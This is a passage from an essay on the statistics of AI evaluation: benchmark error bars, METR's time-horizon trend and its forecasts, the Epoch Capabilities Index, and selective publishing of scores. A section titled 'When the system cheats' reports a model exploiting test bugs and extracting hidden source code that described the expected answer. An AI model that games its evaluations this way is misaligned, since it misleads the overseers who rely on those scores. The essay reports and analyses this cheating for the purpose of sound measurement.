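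The objection is much stronger against some uses of cases than others. A few events can't establish a comparative static, such as how much longer companies test when they trust each other more, but one clear case can refute a claim that something never happens. OpenAI stopped important training runs in August, at what it called "great cost", before any competitor had announced a similar pause. Unless that account is badly misleading, the claim that AI companies never slow down on their own is false.

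Each case also provides more than one piece of evidence, because it includes dates, reasons and a sequence of decisions. OpenAI suspended its riskiest runs straight after the attack, restored them one at a time as each met the new security rules, and tightened its monitoring again after its findings about Astra on 7 August. A company that was waiting for its rivals would have had little reason to restart its runs in that order. These details come from OpenAI, so outside evaluators should check them against its internal records.

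The next decision can test predictions made in advance. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January 2027, and Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on security. If security is the real reason for the delay, the date should depend on that progress and not on what OpenAI and Google release. The evaluators inside Anthropic could record its security goals now and report in January whether it has met them. If Anthropic starts pretraining without having met them, soon after a rival releases a stronger model, competition will be the better explanation. If it meets them and still waits for its rivals to slow down, that will be the best evidence so far for the kind of behaviour Fudenberg and Koh describe.

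## Error bars on benchmark scores

Researchers who model AI developers have only a few companies to study, but evaluators can ask an AI system thousands of questions in a day. Evaluators have difficulty deciding what the answers are evidence of. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggested treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Much of the later work on benchmark statistics builds on this idea or criticizes it.

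### From a score to a margin

Miller splits the score on question i into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$x_i$ is the average score the system would get if it answered that question many times, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of a single answer. A benchmark score therefore depends on chance twice, in which questions are on the test and in how the system happens to answer them. When answers are simply right or wrong, both are included in the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

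$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a system that gets 70% on 200 questions, this is 3.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 6.4 points either way.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent of one another, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage. A system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. If the questions come in groups of m, and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

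$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With questions in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 2.5. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, from 6.4 points to about 10, and the 200 questions give as much information as 80 independent ones.

Miller found that this adjustment can make a large difference. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for these groups tripled its standard error. For RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

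Comparing two systems on the same questions, by contrast, makes the margin smaller. Suppose system A gets 140 of the 200 questions right and system B gets 128, a lead of 6 points. If an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin on the lead is 9.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But suppose only A was right on 20 questions, only B was right on 8, and they were both right or both wrong on the other 172. An analyst who uses these question-by-question differences gets a margin of only 5.1 points, and the lead is statistically significant. Even with this method, if two systems disagree this often, an evaluator needs about 1,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks.

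### The same questions or similar ones

In Keller and colleagues' terms, the 6.4-point margin is for generalized accuracy. The error in measuring benchmark accuracy comes only from random variation in the model's answers, and evaluators can reduce that error by asking each question repeatedly.

Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the example comes from differences between questions and one-third from inconsistent answers. The table shows the 95% margins.

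| Times the system answers each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Ten times | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Without limit | 0 points | 5.2 points |

Repeating questions cannot bring the last column below 5.2 points, because the evaluator still has only 200 questions. But an evaluator has to repeat at least some of them to find out how much of the variance comes from inconsistent answers. NIST notes that the standard formula produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

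The right margin of error depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed benchmark as the target for comparing systems on the same problems, and the super-population when the problems stand in for a wider set of tasks.

Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. In the simplest version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that system i answers question j correctly depends on the system's ability, $a_i$, and the question's difficulty, $d_j$:

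$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

A system with an ability of 0.85 has a 70% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (zero), a 46% chance if the question is one unit harder, and an 86% chance if it is one unit easier. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates them together with the abilities.

Keller and colleagues used simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages did, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. That assumption is wrong if a benchmark has mostly very easy and very hard questions. An analyst can check for this by looking at the estimated difficulties, but can't check in the same way whether the questions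 resemble others that nobody has written.

The mixed models also give information that an average does not. The language models scored about 83% both on a set of word problems about simple tables and on a set of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. But their results varied less when they repeated a table problem than when they repeated a logic problem, and varied more between different table problems than between different logic problems. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more, while adding new questions would improve the precision of the table score more.

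### When there are few questions

The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation. They simulated test results for systems whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often the intervals contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

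The formula fails at the extremes. If a system gets all 20 questions right, its margin is zero, but 20 correct answers don't prove that it never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. The choice hardly matters for a score of 70% on 200 questions, where the Wilson interval runs from 63.3% to 75.9% and the usual one from 63.6% to 76.4%.

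In small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions, the only method that worked well at every size was a Bayesian one, which combines the data with a prior, a stated assumption about which values are plausible beforehand. This method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. All these simulations drew their data at random, so they show which formula to use if benchmark questions are random draws, but not whether real benchmark questions meet that condition.

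Some evaluations have even less data, because a single long task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It uses partial pooling, in which results on related tasks influence each other's estimates. Suppose a system passes 40% of tasks on average, and its true success rate typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one kind of task to another. If it passes 9 out of 10 tasks of a new kind, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 55% instead of 90%.

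This is sensible if the new tasks are like the others. But if they involve hacking and the system is exceptionally good at it, pooling will hide the ability a safety evaluator is looking for. Partial pooling therefore needs a second super-population, made up of kinds of task, and the evaluator may have seen only four or five kinds.

A statistical framework can also change what is being estimated without anyone noticing. Luettgau and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, which averages to 78% over all the questions. Their method puts overall performance halfway between the two subjects, at about two-thirds, and they say that the simple average overestimates it. But 78% is correct for this mixture of questions, and two-thirds is correct if coding and reasoning matter equally. Neither weighting came from observing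 what people use the system for.

Luettgau and colleagues do test one of their statistical assumptions. They gave four language models up to ten attempts at each task in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks, the models passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that allows for this all-or-nothing pattern was estimated to predict new data more accurately than the standard one, but the comparison could have favored the standard one. Ten attempts at an all-or-nothing task provide little more information than one, so counting them as ten independent observations would make the margin of error much too small.

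### Nobody drew the questions

Evaluators rarely draw benchmark questions at random, so the super-population can look like a fiction that makes the formula usable. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on using language models to select studies for literature reviews, makes a version of this objection. It points out that once a system has classified every abstract for a review, the results cover a complete population. Anyone who still reports an interval should state which other population it refers to.

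Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing conclusions only about questions that exist. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat the benchmark as the population and ask a system only some of its questions. Suppose evaluators choose 200 questions at random from a benchmark of 1,000. If the system gets 70% right and always answers a given question the same way, the margin of error is 5.7 points, and it would fall to zero if they asked all 1,000. Wu and colleagues' method of choosing questions matches the precision of simple random sampling with as few as one-fifth as many questions. Evaluators actually sample the questions in this approach, but their conclusions apply only to that benchmark.

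Most people who read a score want to know more than this. Miller's approach can be defended as a claim about what would happen if the same people wrote another 200 questions in the same way. For the system that got 70%, the second score should be within 9 points of the first in 95% of cases, or within 14 if the questions come in the groups of four described above. The super-population is then all the questions that this way of writing them would produce. It is no more mysterious than the future throws of a die, which also don't exist yet but can be observed by throwing the die again.

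The defence works best for a narrow population. A benchmark plausibly represents the questions its writers would produce under the same instructions, but few readers care about those questions for their own sake. They care about something like "the legal problems that lawyers meet", and there is much less reason to think that the benchmark is a random sample of these. An evaluator who reports a margin of error should therefore state which population it applies to.

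### What happens with new questions

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the adjustment for groups by drawing many small benchmarks from larger pools. One pool was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and produces many versions of each. Qiu gave the problems to a small language model specialised in mathematics. Each draw had 100 problems, either one from each of 100 templates or ten from each of ten templates.

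The scores varied more than three times as much when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 54% with ten. Qiu then used results on 15 other original questions to predict the increase in variation. The typical prediction was a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Widening the intervals to account for problems that share a template brought their coverage to between 93% and 98%.

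A similar test used SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems try to fix problems in 12 software projects. Results from ten earlier submissions predicted the typical variation for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The correction failed for one kind of score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For that score, the widened intervals contained the right value as little as 76% of the time.

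This is good evidence for the adjustment, because Qiu compared its predictions with data that weren't used to make them. But Qiu drew the small benchmarks at random from existing pools. A test of the super-population requires questions written after the evaluators calculated the margin.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems written to match those in the popular benchmark GSM8K in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solve them. According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), some language models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading families showed little or no drop. With about 1,000 problems in each set and scores near 70%, chance alone should rarely produce a gap of more than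 4 points. A 4-point margin was therefore roughly right for the leading models but too small for some others.

*Excess Separability* also lists possible reasons for such a gap. The models may have memorised the old problems or overfitted to their style, or the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody matched. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was at least part of the reason.

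*VeRA* (2026) gives more recent evidence from 16 language models that answered both original questions and new variants of them. On two of the four benchmarks, the average score changed by about a point or less. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, it fell by 13.2 points more than on a control benchmark whose variants came from the same process. The drop was about twice as large for the 2024 competition as for the 2025 one, as one would expect if older problems had more time to enter the models' training data. Because each variant is based on an original question, this comparison detects familiarity well but shows less about how scores would vary on completely new problems.

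*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people post online, so new ones keep appearing without researchers commissioning them. Only 56 of the puzzles it tested were newer than the stated training data of most of its nine language models. The difference between a model's scores on these and on the oldest puzzles had a standard error of about 8 points, so even a 15-point drop could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop, the researchers would need about 800 new puzzles, even if they knew the score on old puzzles exactly.

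The new questions must also come from the same procedure, which is hard to ensure. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did 1.0 point worse on multiple-choice questions about news events from after its training data ended than on questions about earlier events. When another language model reworded the questions but not the answer options, GPT-4 did 2.8 points better on the later events.

Asking language models to write the new questions is cheaper but changes the procedure even more. *YourBench* (2025) did this for seven subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, using Wikipedia articles. The new questions seemed harder, but they ranked the tested models in the same order by average score. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) used textbooks to recreate part of the harder MMLU-Pro, and found a correlation of 0.78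 between the new and old scores. These results suggest that the order of models carries over to new questions better than their scores do, much as comparative statics are easier to test than predicted levels. They don't test a margin of error, because if every model scored 20 points lower on the new questions, the correlation would be perfect but nearly every interval would miss the new score.

### A fairer test of the margin

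For a fairer test, the original writers would write a second set of questions some months later, with the same instructions and the same rules for rejecting questions. Randomly splitting one set of 400 questions would be too easy a test, because each half really would be a random sample and the margin would be about right by design. The evaluators should also include systems whose training ended before either set existed. If those systems also score lower on the second set, its questions are probably harder. If only newer systems score lower, they have probably seen the first set.

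The evaluators would need many pairs of benchmarks, not just many systems tested on one pair. If the second set happens to be harder, all the systems will score lower, and 20 missed intervals will be evidence of little more than one unlucky set. With 20 separate pairs, four or more misses would occur less than 2% of the time if the margins were correct, but 77% of the time if each interval had only a three-quarters chance of holding.

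A NIST programme that began in July 2026 could make this easier. Researchers can contribute datasets that developers never see, and NIST will test leading AI systems on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. If contributors later wrote a second dataset in the same way, NIST could run the same systems on both.

### Precise scores for the wrong ability

Even a margin that passed this test would cover only sampling error. It would not show whether the questions measure the ability they are named for, which is called construct validity. Miller remains "agnostic" about the merits of particular benchmarks, which is reasonable in a paper on statistics, but also describes the super-population as a way to study the "underlying skill". This assumes that the questions require the skill, since otherwise doing well on them would not be evidence of it.

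Suppose a benchmark called "legal reasoning" has 200 questions, and most of them can be answered by remembering famous cases. A system with a good memory and little ability to reason gets 70%. If the lawyers who wrote the questions write 200 more, they will probably rely on famous cases again, and the system will again get about 70%. The second score falls within the margin of error of the first, but the benchmark's name is still wrong. With 20,000 such questions, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, and the score would be a very precise measure of memory.

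Slantchev found the same kind of fault in the data on deterrence, where a variable did not measure what it was described as measuring. In AI evaluation, questions that test one ability in people may test another in a language model. NIST reports a sign of this in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 language models. Different things may be hard for people and for language models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

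Evaluators can test construct validity by changing or removing information that the answer should depend on. In the legal benchmark, they could alter the facts of each famous case so that the correct answer changes. A system that reasons should then change its answer instead of repeating the one it remembers. If a system scores nearly as well on a reading test after evaluators remove the passages, the test is not measuring reading.

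Evaluators can also compare scores with performance on real work. Suppose system A beats system B on the legal benchmark, but experienced lawyers who don't know which system wrote which memo prefer B's. The benchmark may be measuring the wrong thing, or the lawyers may be judging style more than reasoning. The evaluators could test which by asking the lawyers to mark specific errors of law instead of choosing a favourite. If B's memos also contain fewer errors, a firm that wants help with legal memos should choose B, even if the margin of error on A's benchmark lead is small.

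## METR's time horizon and its trend line

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR proposed measuring AI systems by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. This expresses difficulty in a familiar unit, whereas a benchmark score of 70% doesn't show how hard the questions were. They plotted the horizons of successive systems against their release dates and fitted a line, which many people now use to forecast what AI will be able to do.

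### From task times to a trend

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) When METR has no reliable time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that these times put very different tests on one scale, from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take a working day.

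The AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each system's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's model is much like the mixed model NIST tried on benchmark questions, except that it uses the logarithm of human time instead of estimated difficulty.

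A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length is an average, and the chance varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends working, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

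The last step is the trend. If the best systems' horizon doubles every D days, then T days after it stood at $h_0$ it will be

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{T/D}.$$

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line.

The curve and the trend are separate models. The curve implies that one system's success depends on task length in a particular way, and the trend implies that the horizon grows at a constant rate from system to system. A system that did as well on ten-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks would show that its curve was wrong, even if its horizon fell exactly on the trend line. The trend would be wrong if the next system had four times the predicted horizon, even if each system's curve fitted perfectly.

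### What one system's curve predicts

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values determine the curve. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, multiplied by $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so β is about 0.58. The curve implies a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

To check the last figure, METR would need to run Opus 4.5, with the same tools and budget, on new 16-hour tasks of the same kind, timed on people who had completed them. The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take 16 hours or more. Even if the 33% figure is right, Opus 4.5 would fail all five about 13% of the time. METR would need nearly 50 such tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 33% from one of 15%. Repeating the same five would help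 little, because a system tends to pass a task every time or fail it every time.

METR has tested the curve on shorter tasks. It grouped similar tasks into families, left out one family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The most accurate version gave every system the same slope, which suggests the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each. Under that version, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of a little over eight hours, compared with 12 hours under METR's usual curve.

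The usual curve is also sensitive to mistakes on trivial tasks. A failure on a task with a 99.9% predicted chance of success counts ten times as much against the fit as a failure on a task with a 50% chance, so a few careless errors flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. It would also lower its predicted success on 48-hour tasks from about 30% to about 17%, although its results on long tasks had not changed.

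*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, which better predicted results held out of the fit. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This counts against METR's curve, but researchers could still measure horizons with Fithian's curve and fit a trend to them.

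### What the 2025 trend predicted

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. If the trend had continued, the best system would have reached about 190 minutes by February 2026, but METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, nearly four times as long.

METR changed its method between the two estimates. The 60-minute horizon is from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The 12-hour horizon is from after 3 March, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had penalised steep slopes and made the curves too flat. The correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so it can't explain why Opus 4.6 came out above the prediction.

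The measurement is also very uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours, and concludes that the recent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. But even five hours is well above the predicted 190 minutes. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, still more than twice the prediction. The 207-day rate could still be right only if METR had substantially underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and overestimated Opus 4.6.

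METR's January update gave faster growth rates for more recent periods. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon and applies each rate for almost a year.

| Doubling time | Systems used to estimate it | Prediction for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 6.3 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | 15 hours |

METR published the two faster rates before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the model's result was a fair test of them. The interval for Opus 4.6 excludes the first prediction but includes the other two.

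### Whether growth is still exponential

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but METR finds a shorter doubling time when it leaves out the older systems, so a single rate since 2019 no longer describes the data well. Growth may have been exponential at one rate until about 2024 and at a faster rate afterwards, and Kwa and colleagues had already noted signs of faster growth in 2024. But if forecasters may change the rate whenever the trend line doesn't fit new data, calling growth exponential rules out very little, because almost any smooth growth looks exponential over a short enough period.

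The claim becomes testable when someone states a rate and a rival in advance. For example, a constant doubling time could be tested against one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. If the doubling time starts at 89 days, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year under the first prediction and 32-fold under the second. METR's interval for a single system often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, so the result for one new system could easily fit both predictions. After two years, the predictions would differ by a factor of about 270, which is much easier to detect if the tests include long enough tasks.

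In 2025, METR compared several types of curve and found that an exponential fitted the data up to March of that year much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The lack of a slowdown is a reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

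Fithian's result may explain some of the acceleration. The leading systems of 2023 and early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes. In that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so a modest improvement could have lengthened the systems' horizons a great deal. The result doesn't explain the growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours, which happened above that range.

### The choice of tasks

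METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. It calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from those it has. These tasks are not a random sample, so the intervals have the same weakness as other benchmarks' margins of error.

The move to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much METR's estimates depend on its choice of tasks. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the systems hadn't changed. These shifts helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

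*How to game the METR plot* objects that the leading systems' progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. A developer could therefore raise its system's horizon by training on a few topics, even by accident. One of the 2025 paper's authors, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This is a better defense of how wide the intervals are than of how people use them. In a January 2026 note for METR, another of the main authors complained that many people overstate the measurements' precision.

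Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have times from people who completed them. The other lengths are estimates, and METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably the most overestimated, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best systems. One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

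Errors like these affect the trend less than the horizons. If the recorded time for every task were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who succeed at a task tend to be faster. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

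An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, their times would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than it seems. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

### When the system cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

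How cheating is scored can make a large difference to a system's results. In ten attempts at long tasks, an imaginary system succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. The table gives its success rate under three rules for scoring cheating, along with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same rules.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Imaginary system | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
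|---|---|---|
| As failures | 30% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out | 60% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | 80% | Over 270 hours |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This is right for measuring how often the system does what it was asked to do, but it may underestimate the system's ability, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the system would have done about as well on them as on the others. That is doubtful here, since leaving them out left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. A better way to estimate honest ability would be to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again.

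METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 36 hours by then, so GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the trend under the first rule and far above it under the third. METR judged that the system was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on its scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible basis for a safety assessment, but if METR uses the trend to interpret a result, that result can't also be a test of the trend.

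### Human time and real work

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to using human time to measure their difficulty. A task can take people a long time and be easy for a computer, or the reverse. METR can still check whether human time predicts AI success, and in its results success does fall as tasks get longer. Fithian's refit supports a narrower version of the objection, since human time gives little information about difficulty for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

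Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can't infer anything about the automation of real jobs from the graph, because its tasks are too unrealistic and its human testers too few and unrepresentative. METR agrees with much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It also warns that its estimates of how long tasks take people are for someone new to a project. METR replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different starting levels. This supports using the trend in a field METR has measured, but not reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of any professional's work.

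OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve applies to these tasks, and each group behaves like a task from the middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 2.2 hours, a rate of one doubling every five months.

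Two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape, because some curve of this kind will always pass through both. But the October curve implies about 25% success on tasks of eight to 16 hours. If OpenAI found that its agents completed 5% or 45% of them, METR's curve would be a poor description of research work. The five-month doubling is a weaker test of the trend, because OpenAI's researchers may give their agents harder jobs as the agents improve.

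METR has since tried to measure this kind of work itself, and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. AI did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, for example, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR could also check whether the 33% was right by running Opus 4.5 on the longer tasks.

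### A second scale

Once the best systems have outgrown METR's tasks, forecasters can turn to another fitted scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates it from scores on many benchmarks, with a curve similar to METR's:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The fit estimates all three from the scores, so nobody has to time people doing the tasks. But a point on the index has no meaning outside the index.

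Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that, among the systems METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points of ECI. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The index is also used to measure how fast AI is progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

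Naam compared the time horizons inferred from ECI with company data. By his calculation, AI completes real tasks 80% of the time only if they take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The gap may be much smaller, because someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Adjusting for that could reduce the factor of 33 to about three. Some of the remaining gap may come from applying the rule of thumb to systems stronger than those it was based on, so the gap doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong.

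The index also assumes that capability has a single dimension. If so, systems should rank in the same order on every group of benchmarks, apart from chance. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index and has the highest score ever on its mathematical version, but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version. By the rule of thumb, three points correspond to a 50% longer horizon, so such a reversal would matter to someone choosing a system to write software.

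One reversal could be due to chance. To test whether one dimension is enough, Epoch AI could compute a software score for each system from half of its software benchmarks and use that score to predict the system's results on the other half. If the software score repeatedly predicted new systems' results better than the full index did, one dimension would not be enough. The index might still be adequate for showing how fast AI in general is improving.

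A successful test also would not show that the index measures fitness for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

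## Benchmark scores when developers respond to them

AI developers know that customers and investors read their benchmark scores, and can act on this before any score appears. The usual margin of error accounts only for chance, so an analyst interpreting a score also needs a model of the developer's incentives. That model has to include the statistical noise, because some tactics benefit the developer only when scores are noisy.

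### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each of which would correctly answer 70% of the questions in a super-population. It privately tests each variant on a separate random sample of 200 of these questions and publishes only the highest score. Nobody has cheated, and each of the ten scores has a correct standard error of 3.2 points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 75%. The 95% interval around that score contains the true score of 70% only if none of the ten scores was more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance of that is $0.975^{10}$, or 78%.

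| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score | Chance that its 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 95% |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 78% |
| 27 | 6.5 points | 50% |
| 50 | 7.3 points | 28% |

If all ten variants answer the same 200 questions, an easy set raises every score. The developer can then exploit only chance differences between variants. In the earlier example, where a third of the variance came from inconsistent answers, the inflation would be about 3 points instead of 5.

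The developer could remove the inflation by testing the best-scoring variant on new questions and publishing only the second result. Readers could roughly correct for the inflation if they knew how many variants the developer had tested.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

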